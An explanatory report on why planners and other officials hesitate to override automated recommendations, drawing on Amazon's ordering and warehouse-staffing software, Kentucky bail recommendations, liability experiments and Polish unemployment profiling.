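# Why planners hesitate to override automated recommendations, how this delays action in a crisis, and what designs help

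## What is an override, and what does it cost the person who makes one?

Planning software works out how much of each product a company should order, when to order it and where to send it. Large organisations depend on it because they have too many of these decisions for people to make by hand. Dollar General, an American discount chain with 21,000 stores and 34 distribution centres, is using AI to unify its forecasting, replenishment and allocation, as Stroh (2026) reported in *Dollar General deploys AI across distribution centers, stores*.

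*Planners* use such software to help them decide on orders, stock, staffing or allocation. A *recommendation* is the action the software proposes. Some recommendations take effect unless a planner changes them, and others wait for a planner's approval. An *override* is a planner's decision to replace the recommended action with another. It is a *corrective override* if it leads to a better result than the recommendation would have. Many overrides are not corrective, since planners can also override out of habit or because they misread an email.

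### One order, from forecast to release

A warehouse that sells electric fans orders from its supplier once a week, and each delivery takes two weeks to arrive. The figures in this example are invented, but the steps follow the user guides for AWS Supply Chain, a planning product from Amazon's cloud-computing arm.

The software first forecasts demand, mainly from past sales. AWS's *Demand plan* describes a central estimate with lower and upper bounds, and a separate row where the planner can replace the central estimate. For the fans, the estimate is 100 a week.

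The software calculates an order quantity from the forecast. The warehouse has to cover three weeks of sales (one until the next order, two for delivery), or 300 fans, and the company wants 60 more in reserve. It has 150 in stock and 120 on order from earlier weeks, so it needs 360 − 150 − 120 = 90 fans. The supplier's minimum order is 100, so the software recommends 100. A planner who opens the order sees most of this arithmetic. AWS's *Configuring Auto Replenishment* lists the stock on hand, the stock on order, the required quantity, the supplier's minimum and the final suggestion.

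A list of exceptions comes next. In AWS's *Business workflow*, an exception is a product that the software could not plan because a figure such as the delivery time is missing. Other planning software has alerts for items that look likely to cause trouble. Oracle's *Workflow*, a guide to retail planning software, directs planners to the policies that failed automatic approval rules and to the alerts that may call for a change in today's orders. Planners have limited hours, and the software vendor Relex Solutions advises companies to keep the number of exceptions manageable. The fans are not on any of these lists, because their data are complete and the quantity is ordinary.

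Then the order goes to review. The company's rules either approve it automatically or flag it for a planner, who can approve it or change the quantity or dates. At a scheduled time, the software sends all approved orders to the purchasing system.

Now suppose the planner hears that the 120 fans already on order will never arrive, because the supplier's workers are on strike. The software still counts them. Without them the warehouse needs 210 fans, and the recommendation of 100 is less than half of that. The planner, who has another supplier in mind, can step in at several points:

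- change this one order from 100 to 210;
- raise the forecast, a crude way to the same end;
- correct the record of what is on order;
- change a setting, such as the supplier's delivery time, that feeds into every order placed there.

How long a change lasts depends on whether the planner overrides the forecast or edits the orders. In AWS Supply Chain, forecast overrides carry over to the next planning cycle, but the next scheduled run replaces edited orders with new ones, even if the planner has marked them as firm. A planner who expects a month of trouble and edits only the orders may have to make the same correction repeatedly.

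### What the planner pays

The planner can approve the 100 fans with a click, but ordering 210 may take much more work, depending on the company's rules. A *justification requirement* is a rule that people must give a reason or get approval to override a recommendation, but not to follow it. Amazon has applied such a rule to its own planners. The planner then bears two kinds of cost. The *procedural cost* is the time and effort spent on forms, calls and waiting for an answer. The *social cost* is the risk of harm to the planner's standing, career or legal position. Even a form that takes ten seconds to fill in can carry a large social cost if a manager will read it after a bad quarter.

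In the simplest arrangement, the planner doesn't have to give a reason for an override. On the AWS ordering screen, for example, the planner types a new quantity and chooses "Update and Approve".

Entering a reason code takes slightly more work. The planner picks an explanation from a list, and the AWS forecasting screen won't accept an override without one. The options are promotion, holiday, seasonal, new product, product rampdown and "others". None of the specific options fits a strike or a lost shipment, so a planner responding to a disruption has to choose "others" and may add a note. SAP's *Creating a Reason Code*, a lesson for users of a rival product, describes the benefits of such codes: they make planners accountable for changes, preserve knowledge that only one person might otherwise have, and let the company study later which kinds of change improved its forecasts. Companies can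 still choose how strictly to require codes, and from whom. On an SAP forum, Kristof (2017) asked whether the software could force sales managers to enter a code while leaving it voluntary for demand planners. The reply noted that codes were optional by default and that a company could switch off the whole dialogue box.

Free text takes more thought because the planner has to compose the explanation. According to AWS's *Editing Forecasts*, planners using Amazon's newer planning product type their change into a chat panel, giving the period, the products and sites, the new figure and the reason. Its example is a 15% increase for a planned promotion.

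Needing a supervisor's approval adds a delay and a second person who may refuse. The best evidence on how people respond comes from American child welfare. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) cites earlier research in which frontline workers asked a supervisor for approval when they considered an algorithmic decision incorrect. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) describes caseworkers who avoided asking. Their assessment tool, CANS, produced scores that set a rate of payment. When the rate seemed too low, they could request an exceptional one, but that needed a supervisor's approval. Frustrated caseworkers found it easier to manipulate the scores until the tool produced a higher rate. Planners work under different pressures, and a fan order doesn't decide a child's placement,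 but a planner who adjusts the forecast to get the order quantity she wants is doing much the same thing.

Later review, in which someone else examines the override after the outcome is known, can be the heaviest burden, even though it may take none of the planner's time on the day. The records needed for such a review are already routine. AWS (2023), for example, described a list that shows who made each override, when, by how much and why. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), which proposes a forecasting system for medicines, would require signed adjustments and an authorised review history for every published revision. This requirement is sound because without such records a company may later blame or credit the model for a change that a person made, but the records also identify who made each override that went wrong.

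Some drawbacks of overriding don't depend on a rule. The AWS dashboard displays a "Purchase Order Automation Percentage", the share of order requests that the software approves automatically and releases without a change to the quantity. Every quantity override lowers this percentage, even one that corrects a mistake. If managers treat it as a target, the planner who orders 210 fans makes the department look worse.

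### Why a planner might approve a wrong order

Imagine three planners who each approve an order for 100 fans. The first has found the software reliable for two years and sees no reason to doubt it today. The second has 300 orders to clear before lunch and approves this one without checking it. This is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. The third knows about the strike and thinks 100 is far too few, but she approves the order anyway because a change needs a manager's signature and she would be held responsible for a surplus of fans in October.

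The order records are identical in all three cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know what each planner believed when approving the order, which ordering systems do not normally store. The distinction matters because better training might help the planner who did not look but would do nothing for the one who had already spotted the error. Only she is reluctant to override in the strict sense, because she disagrees with the recommendation but approves it anyway. Such disagreement can be missing from the records entirely. The files of the caseworkers who adjusted their scores, for example, would show no disagreement with the tool.

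People can also err in the other direction, by rejecting automated advice even when it is better than their own judgment. This tendency is called *algorithm aversion*. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) found something close to it in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, which combines two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving to AI-based forecasts. Managers made larger adjustments after errors by a system labelled AI than after the same errors by a traditional model. But they did not reject AI forecasts outright, since they made smaller adjustments as the forecasts improved.

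Overriding is common in some workplaces. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* analyses 19,417 item-store combinations in a supermarket chain and finds that store managers consistently changed the automated order advice. They might do so because they think the system performs poorly, or because their own incentives differ from its aim of minimising cost. In child welfare, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined workers who decided which reports of possible abuse to investigate, during a period when their software miscalculated some risk scores. The workers changed their decisions after the tool was introduced but did not always follow it, and their freedom to contradict it reduced the effect of the wrong scores. They could still find the correct case history in another system, an advantage that planners often lack.

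So planners do not simply obey software by nature. If they are reluctant to override it, we should look for that reluctance where overriding has a downside for them and following does not.

### What a disruption changes

In an ordinary week, the software makes scattered errors, such as ordering too many fans and too few kettles, and a planner can correct the worst by hand. But a port closure or supplier strike affects every product that comes through that port or from that supplier. Because the software bases its forecasts and delivery times on data from when the port was open, it can go wrong on hundreds of items on the same morning.

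New data do not always correct this quickly, and they can make it worse. Kazemzadeh and Naderi point out that sales records measure transactions, which fall when stock runs out even if customers still want the product. Software that treats the fall as weaker demand will recommend ordering less of the product that has run out. Late deliveries cause a similar problem. By default, AWS Supply Chain stops counting an order once its expected delivery date has passed, but a company can set it to keep counting for some days longer. Until that date, the software still counts the 120 fans, whatever the planner has heard about the strike.

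In an ordering experiment reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants saw an order recommended by a large language model and then set the final quantity. In one version of the task, some orders never arrived, but a conventional ordering algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit. In the later periods, participants persistently ordered more than the language model had recommended. Their changes also tended to jump just after demand did. People were not the only possible source of correction, since the language model could in principle have detected the lost orders too. Reacting quickly is also not always right. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) reviews earlier research in which manual adjustments introduced bias and overreaction. Planners have the strongest case for an override when they have specific knowledge. McKinley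 and colleagues advise them to step in only when they have information the system lacks about an event such as a supplier strike, bad weather or a competitor's supply problems.

When hundreds of items go wrong together, the small amount of work each override takes can add up to a long delay. Software makers have reduced some of this work. AWS lets planners upload forecast overrides in a file of up to 1,000 rows, though every row must carry a reason code. A broader remedy is to reset the assumptions behind the orders, and Oracle has advised users of its replenishment software to review delivery times, supplier minimums and alert thresholds when conditions change. Changing one such setting can correct many orders at once, but a wrong change can also spoil many, which is a reason for companies to restrict who may make it.

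### How much planning still passes through people

The research firm Gartner, which sells advice on the subject, expects most planning decisions to keep involving people for years. Its autumn 2026 forecast, which Gibson (2026) reported in *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth*, is that by 2030 only 5% of organisations with some planning automation will make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously. A survey reported alongside the forecast measured spending instead. It covered 243 senior leaders at large organisations in late 2025 and found that 83% of the organisations had spent at least $3 million on automating supply chain planning.

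Six months earlier, Gartner had made a much bolder forecast. Its March press release, *60% of Supply Chain Disruptions Will Be Resolved Without Human Intervention* (2026), gave 2031 as the date. The two forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, because one counts disruptions and the other counts planning decisions, but it is hard to see how software could resolve most disruptions alone while making so few planning decisions alone. Even in March, Gartner advised companies to limit full automation to low-risk decisions for now.

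Replenishment orders like the one for the fans are among the most likely to lose their human approval step, since Gartner counts them as routine. Retailers are moving in that direction. The department store chain Macy's, for example, is extending an AI forecasting tool for replenishment from a pilot to wider use, according to Stroh (2026) in *Macy's rolls out AI inventory replenishment tool*. Planners could still override orders that are approved automatically, but their overrides would be more conspicuous because they would interrupt a process that runs without them. Planners may also have fewer colleagues. Nearly half of supply chains have cut staff over the past two years, by an average of 10.5% and mainly because of AI, according to Gartner figures that Gibson (2026) reported in *AI drives supply chain headcount down*. Unless the software also sends them fewer orders to review, the remaining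 planners will have less time to check each one and argue for a different number.

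## What happened at Amazon when planners had to justify overrides?

Amazon used to rely on planners called vendor managers to decide how much of each product to buy. The vendor manager for Tide, for example, worked out how much detergent each warehouse needed and when it had to arrive, then agreed a price with Tide and placed the order. During the 2010s Amazon moved much of this work to software, in a programme that became known as "hands off the wheel". At first vendor managers could easily override the software. Later they had to justify doing so, and they became reluctant to try.

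### How ordering moved to software

Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems* describes a small team that was trying in 2011 to automate buying and stock management. The team began with a randomised trial on media products, managing some in the traditional way and others with algorithms for several months. People could still override the algorithms but did so only a small percentage of the time, and Amazon extended the approach to other categories, such as groceries.

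Around 2014, someone at a high-level meeting suggested automating these categories completely. Someone else replied that "all hell will break loose". Amazon automated them anyway and reports that products were in stock more often and costs fell.

This is limited support for removing people. The trial compared the traditional method with algorithms that people could correct, so it didn't show how the algorithms would have done uncorrected. The step in 2014 came closer to testing that, but Amazon's account includes no figures for it and no mention of a comparison group.

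The journalist Alex Kantrowitz describes the same years from inside the retail division in his book *Always Day One*, excerpted in TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*. In 2012 senior leaders began asking whether people needed to do the forecasting, pricing and purchasing. Staff called the effort Project Yoda. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that November as director of machine learning, found that textbook methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products but failed on those that sold sporadically, and Amazon had 20 million products to forecast. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing them with what staff had actually ordered. Once the predictions were good enough, the ordering tools showed them to vendor managers as advice.

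In 2015 the project became Hands off the Wheel, and vendor managers were supposed to let the system do the work. Senior managers set high targets for the percentage of actions in the retail division that should involve no human. Each override lowered that percentage, as with the automation percentage on the AWS dashboard, but here the percentage was a target. Senior managers also discouraged manual changes, and some changes needed approval from a category manager, whom Kantrowitz describes as a quasi-CEO.

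### The campaign that the forecast missed

Bloomberg reported on the programme in June 2018, in a story that also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*. In its example of an override, a brand tells Amazon that it is about to advertise a product heavily, but the algorithm does not account for the extra demand and orders too little. In the early days, the manager who got the news could simply order more. Amazon increasingly discouraged such changes as the forecasts improved, and staff had to justify any override. Bloomberg's sources said this requirement and the push to automate made staff reluctant to override the software.

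The manager should have been able to justify the override easily by pointing to the brand's message. But she couldn't know that the campaign would work. If it failed, Amazon would have unsold stock and she would have to explain why she had ordered it. If she left the order alone and the product sold out, the shortage would look like a forecasting error, and she would be protected from blame because she had followed the recommendation. Bloomberg's sources did not spell out this reasoning, so it is only a plausible explanation of the reluctance they described.

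A vendor manager who had to defend her own figure would also have found it hard to argue with the software's, because she would have struggled to find out how the software had reached it. Amazon Science's account, from about 2022, quotes a vice president on the questions that sellers and others ask about their stock, such as why they suddenly have more of it. Answering one of these questions could take hundreds of hours of work.

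Vendor managers were also losing some of the conversations in which they might have heard about a campaign. Around 2016, Amazon began negotiating "lightning deals", its short sales promotions, through an online portal. Brands used to call their vendor manager about these deals, but now they logged in and software determined whether Amazon wanted the deal and how many units it would buy. Without those calls, a manager was less likely to hear news that would justify overriding an order.

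### How much the accounts can support

Bloomberg mentioned the reluctance in a single sentence, which it attributed to "people familiar with the matter". It did not report how many overrides managers gave up, how long a justification took or whether any order went out late as a result. The report is therefore evidence that Amazon required justifications and that people disliked giving them, but not that the requirement delayed anything.

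Kantrowitz's book backs up part of the story. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told him that she and her colleagues lost much of their freedom over orders, even when preparing for a big holiday. However, the two former employees whom Bloomberg quoted by name on the software, Kwon and Neil Ackerman, both appear in the book, so we shouldn't count the two accounts as fully independent.

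Staff may also have overridden the software less because they had come to trust it, as Bloomberg reported many had. Overrides were already uncommon in Amazon's early trial, when people were free to make them, so a low rate later would not by itself show that the rule had deterred anyone.

Both accounts also describe the years before the pandemic, so neither can show how the rule worked when demand and supply changed everywhere at once. Amazon Science credits the company's automated systems and distribution capacity with helping it cope with COVID, but does not discuss whether managers overrode those systems during the crisis, or wanted to.

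### Why Amazon wanted fewer overrides

Kwon favored the automation. She told Bloomberg that expensive employees had been spending a lot of their time on work that Amazon should have automated, and she said of the software, "It's a better model." Staff were happy to hand over tedious jobs such as managing inventory spreadsheets.

Managers had too many products to keep working the old way. In a second excerpt in TheWrap, Herbrich said that a vendor manager could handle a few hundred products twenty years earlier, and that the number had since risen to between 10,000 and 100,000. An Amazon spokesperson cautioned that he meant these numbers only as an example. At one minute per product, a manager would need more than four working weeks to go through 10,000 products once.

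Herbrich also wanted managers to look for errors in the algorithm's inputs instead of changing the quantities it produced. Amazon's system once failed to produce forecasts for some basic fashion products, including white socks, which should be easy to predict. He ordered a review and found that misspellings and variant spellings had left Amazon with 58,000 colour categories. After staff standardised the colours, the forecasts returned to normal. If managers had only typed in the missing sock orders, the fault would have remained for the next product.

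This works well for a lasting fault in the data. It works for the advertising campaign only if planners can enter campaigns into the system. Promotions were a known weakness. Amazon has acknowledged that before the pandemic its models were less good at forecasting demand for Prime Day, its annual sale, because the dates and types of deals change from year to year. Its scientists then improved the models.

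Software can beat the people it replaces and still fall short of what the company needs. In Amazon Science's *The evolution of Amazon's inventory planning system*, the head of the supply chain team recalls realising as early as 2016 that the automated system then in use would not meet customers' growing expectations. Amazon tested a replacement three times in live operation between 2018 and 2020. Most things went wrong in the second test, and the team had to fix the bugs before the new system could go live.

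Amazon (2020) said the programme was meant to automate tasks and reassign staff to building new products, and many vendor managers did move into such jobs. But a former employee told Kantrowitz that some product categories had gone from 12 people to three in two years. Even if the other nine moved to new jobs, fewer people were left in those categories to notice a bad order.

Amazon had good reasons to discourage routine overrides, but those reasons do not apply to a manager who has just heard about a campaign and so has information the software lacks. Neither Bloomberg nor Kantrowitz mentions an exemption for such managers. Neither account has the data to show whether their overrides would have improved results overall.

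### The warehouse managers who kept overriding

In July 2026, eight years after Bloomberg's story, Business Insider reported the opposite problem at Amazon. Internal documents and Slack messages showed that warehouse managers were bypassing software that recommended where their staff should work, according to the report. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gave a detailed account of it in *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026).

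The software includes a tool called DOPLERS, which calculates staffing plans. Another tool, Full Facility Load Balancing, recommends moving workers between areas as package volume changes. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), it rechecks staffing about every three minutes, and internal documents projected that it could save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. Amazon disputes those figures and says they come from hypothetical models.

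Some managers ignored the recommendations, and others asked engineers to switch the automation off. Internal documents also contained complaints about overstaffing and about managers who hid hours by editing time records. Like the child welfare caseworkers who manipulated their scores, the managers who edited records overrode the system and also left their employer with false data.

The managers had specific complaints:

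- the software reacted to a brief dip in packages by recommending staff cuts;
- it pulled people away from urgent work;
- it stopped managers from reassigning workers who had nothing to do;
- after its staffing changes, packages circled the building instead of going through the first time.

One manager asked on Slack whether the software understood that a tall, heavy man was better at a certain task than a small woman of 67. The manager may have been right about those two workers, but an employer has good legal reasons not to build software that assigns work by age.

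In an internal document, Amazon concluded from the resistance that manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model. The company planned to track changes more closely and to limit how far managers could depart from the software. One of its measures of success for 2026 was fewer manual interventions in staffing. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quoted a planning document that called "hard enforcement" the "end goal for 2026."

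The documents also argued that Amazon could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. This is partly right, because if managers change every staffing plan, nobody finds out how the original plan would have worked. But under permanent enforcement, Amazon would never find out what the managers would have done better. It could instead enforce the plans on randomly chosen shifts and compare the results, much as it once did with media products. Counting interventions is no substitute, because the count falls whether managers stop making bad changes or good ones.

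Amazon told Business Insider that the story's premise was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of American warehouses, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that it would refine the system before any wider rollout. It also said that the Slack channel was for collecting feedback and included only a handful of managers, and that the planning document was an early one that did not describe the current system. These points are fair about how common the overrides were, which Business Insider's documents did not establish, but they are less convincing about the plan for hard enforcement. The stricter controls were still only a plan when BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* returned to the subject in August 2026.

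### Why one group held back and the other did not

The most obvious difference is how hard it was to override the software. A vendor manager had to justify an override first, and sometimes needed a senior executive to approve it. The warehouse tools started out as advisory. Shortly after Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager asked on Slack for it to be switched off at once and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to suspend it without waiting for the explanation.

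Warehouse managers could also check the software against what they saw. If it took people away from a busy area, they would see packages pile up during the same shift. A vendor manager had to rely on her own forecast or a brand's promise, and might wait weeks to learn whether she had been right. The software she was overriding also had a record of success, while the warehouse staffing tools were still being tested.

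When a vendor manager overrode the software, it lowered the division's hands-off percentage. A warehouse manager, however, could risk more by following the software, because losing workers threatened her own area's productivity. She therefore had a motive to override it both when it was wrong and when it was right but another area needed the workers more. Some overrides may have helped one manager while harming the warehouse as a whole.

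The two cases differ in so many ways that we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the justification requirement. Hard enforcement would remove one difference by making overrides difficult for warehouse managers too. But unless Amazon also changed how it judges the managers, they would still have to answer for the backlog when the software sent their workers elsewhere.

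## Why can following the software feel safer than overriding it?

A planner who overrides a recommendation bears the blame alone if the order goes wrong, whereas one who follows it shares the blame with the people who built the model, chose it and supplied its data. This difference is called asymmetric blame, and the protection a planner gains by following the recommendation is called *reputational cover*.

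Suppose a planner can order either the 100 fans the software recommends or 210, and one of these figures is right. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the software is wrong, but she expects three times as much blame for a wrong override as for following a wrong recommendation. If following a wrong recommendation brings 1 unit of blame, her expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for following the software and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for overriding it. So she orders 100, even though she thinks 210 is more likely to be right.

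Her *override threshold* is how likely an error must seem before she overrides the software. With these invented numbers it is 75%, and with equal blame it would be 50%. If a shortage of fans costs the company twice as much as a surplus, the company would gain on average from an override whenever the chance of an error exceeds about 33%. Between 33% and 75%, following the software is therefore safer for the planner but worse for her employer. Paperwork raises her threshold further, while credit for successful overrides would lower it.

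*Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era*, by Hosseini Dolatabad, summarizes a 2026 vision statement by Cohen and colleagues. According to the summary, the statement discusses research in which workers depend too heavily on algorithms because disagreeing "feels professionally risky". It also covers algorithm aversion, which one small mistake can set off. The summary gives no figures for either reaction, so we have to look for measurements outside supply chains.

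### What changed for judges in Kentucky

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. In 2011, a court officer would phone the judge within 24 hours of the arrest, describe the case and get a decision in a few minutes. The officer also had a risk score from a checklist of factors such as past convictions and missed court dates. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard only the risk level.

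On 8 June 2011, a new state law began recommending release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. If recommendations matter only because they convey a prediction, the change should not have affected judges' decisions, since judges could already hear the risk level. If recommendations also change what judges stand to lose, judges should have become more lenient with low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and treated high-risk defendants as before.

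Her data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised that share by 15 percentage points, an increase of about half. The increase began when the law took effect, and high-risk defendants saw no similar change.

Albright then compared defendants just either side of the cut-off. Those who score 13 and 14 are much alike, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. The officer also calls those with 13 "moderate" risk and those with 14 "high", and defendants with 14 are more likely to have a felony conviction. Both of these differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap in release rates from the later one. She did the same at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

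| Gap in release without money bail | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate versus high risk (13 and 14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low versus moderate risk (5 and 6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Albright needed the second row because the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the 6.2 points could therefore come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time. At the lower boundary, the earlier gap was 80% of the later one, so she inferred that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. At the upper boundary, the label itself could add at most 8.1 points. Removing a fifth of that leaves 4.6 points.

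The recommendation by itself therefore raised the rate of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges released without money bail only 16% of defendants who scored 14, so this is an increase of 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) reported 50% for cases near the cut-off in *Who decides?*, but she used an earlier version of the study.

### Did the judges respond to blame?

Albright thinks the recommendation made release less risky for judges. If a judge releases someone who is then rearrested or misses court, people can see the mistake, but if the judge keeps the person in jail, nobody can find out whether release would have been safe. Albright told McKay that with the recommendation, some of the blame could go to the legislature.

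Her best evidence against the rival theory comes from misdemeanour defendants with a risk score of zero. Judges hardly needed a label to see that these defendants were low risk, yet release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. The recommendation must have done something other than inform judges about risk.

Judges may have followed the recommendation for reasons other than protection from blame. It came from an elected legislature, and some judges may have followed it out of duty. The law also required judges to give a reason if they departed from the recommendation. The reason could be as short as "flight risk", spoken to the officer on the phone. But the requirement began on the same day as the recommendation and applied to the same cases, so Albright's comparison cannot separate their effects. Part of her 30% to 40% may therefore be the effect of this very light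 requirement.

Albright's study did not measure what judges feared, but she offers anecdotes, such as New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A school therapist described the reverse problem, where a tool rates someone as high risk "and you're just going to let them go?" These remarks make Albright's reading plausible. A stronger test would check whether judges about to face an election responded more than other judges.

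The recommendation changed some decisions, perhaps by giving judges reputational cover, but judges still required money in roughly half of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. A later section considers whether those overrides were wise.

The recommendation in Kentucky protected judges when they made the choice whose failures everyone could see. For a planner, both kinds of error are visible, as empty shelves or unsold stock. She may want protection from blame for either one, but the software can provide it only if her managers accept "I followed the system" as an excuse.

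### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

Experiments with mock jurors test more directly whether other people assign blame in this way. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice.

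When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect doctors in the same way. Following the AI therefore protected doctors most when its advice matched ordinary practice. Similarly, a planner may be better protected from blame when following a recommendation that is close to last month's order than when following one that is ten times larger.

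*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) asked participants to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, nearly three-quarters of participants sided with the patient if an AI had spotted the problem, compared with half if the AI had missed it too. But having an AI that made the same mistake did not clearly help the radiologist compared with having no AI. Disagreeing with the software increased blame more clearly than agreeing with it reduced blame.

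This would still make following the software safer, but for a slightly different reason. The planner may gain little by blaming the software for a bad order, but lose a lot by rejecting a figure that turns out to be right.

We should be careful about applying these results to planners. The participants read short descriptions of injured patients and judged them alone, without deliberating as a real jury would. A planner usually answers to a manager, who may know how often the software is wrong. The experiments also covered only bad outcomes, so we can't learn from them how much credit a person gets for a successful override.

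Following the software may not always be safe, either. Green (2022) argues that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms can let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause. A company could similarly treat a planner's click on "approve" as proof that she had checked the order. She would then be blamed for following a bad recommendation, and having followed the software would protect her reputation much less than she had expected.

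### The clerks who rarely changed the computer's result

In Polish job centres, a justification requirement applied to routine work across the whole country. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, dates the profiling system from 27 May 2014 to 15 June 2019. It sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. People in the third profile lost access to most of the regular programmes.

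A clerk entered the answers to 16 questions during an interview, and the software took the answers to eight more from existing records. It then scored all 24 answers and proposed a profile, which the clerk could accept or change.

Clerks could accept the software's profile without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification, and a highlighted warning reminded them that the system recorded all changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that clerks changed only 0.58% of profiles in the early period. About half of the clerks had never changed one.

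AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article from a non-profit group that studies automated decisions, reports that clerks made so few changes to the software's decisions mainly because they lacked the time to consider them in detail. They also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The article gives no figures for either reason, so we can't tell how much more the lack of time mattered.

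Clerks were short of time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each clerk, and the average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes. A clerk in a hurry might miss a wrong profile, or notice it but not have time to justify overriding it.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska emphasise the justification required for an override. It was a procedural burden because it took time to write, and a social one because the ministry could inspect it afterwards.

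Clerks had less to fear from accepting a wrong profile than from correcting it, because an ordinary mistake by the software could easily go unnoticed, while every correction left a record of the clerk's reasons. Unemployed people often did not know which profile the clerk had assigned them, and they had no formal way to appeal it, though some complained through administrative law.

### What later research found

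The rate of under 1% comes from the first months, when offices had to profile everyone already registered as well as new arrivals. Clerks probably made more corrections in later years, according to *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021). *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) gives a later figure of below 4%, which is still low but could be several times the early rate.

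A low correction rate does not tell us how often clerks disagreed with the software. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues came closer to measuring this with a 2019 survey of 190 job centres, which questioned one randomly chosen clerk in each. It asked what clerks did when a profile seemed wrong to them:

| When the profile seemed wrong | Share of clerks |
|---|---|
| Always corrected it | 18% |
| Mostly corrected it | 40% |
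| Corrected it about half the time | 9% |
| Mostly left it | 24% |
| Never corrected it | 9% |

A third of the clerks said they usually or always let a result stand when they thought it was wrong. This is the best evidence in the Polish research that people knowingly follow bad recommendations. However, the clerks were reporting on themselves, and some may have been unwilling to admit how rarely they intervened.

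But most clerks said they usually corrected results they thought wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they constantly saw errors and were too frightened to act. If "mostly" means three times in four and "mostly left it" means correcting one in four, the clerks would have corrected nearly 60% of the profiles they thought wrong. If they changed fewer than 4% of all profiles, they would have disagreed with only about 7% or fewer by the time the result appeared. This calculation is rough because the survey counts a busy clerk the same as one who saw few people, but it shows that a low override rate doesn't necessarily mean clerks suppressed many objections.

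Some disagreements never reached that stage because, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur note, clerks had already steered the software's results through the answers they entered. Like the American child welfare caseworkers, they could get a different result without recording an override. At other times, clerks had to choose an imperfect answer simply to complete the form. The questionnaire had no option for homelessness, for example, so one clerk recorded "too much competition" when the underlying problem was having no address.

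Drawing on interviews, documents and statistics, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. They attribute this reluctance partly to policy and to conditions in each office. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) adds professional and technological factors. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer effectively made the decision in many offices, while in others its result was only one part of a wider assessment. The national rules were the same everywhere, so they alone cannot explain these differences.

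### Being accountable for the right thing

Accountability can also make people check more carefully, which is a reason for organisations to keep holding them accountable when they work with software.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, gave participants a simulated flying task with an automated aid. The aid sometimes missed a problem and sometimes gave an instruction that more reliable instruments contradicted. Participants who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who did not. They had a reason to check the other instruments, because agreeing with the aid would not excuse a wrong answer.

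Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed a larger body of experiments and found that how accountability affects people's thinking depends much on the audience. People think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to someone well informed, whose opinion they don't know and who cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to move towards it, and those who have to explain a decision they have already made tend to defend it.

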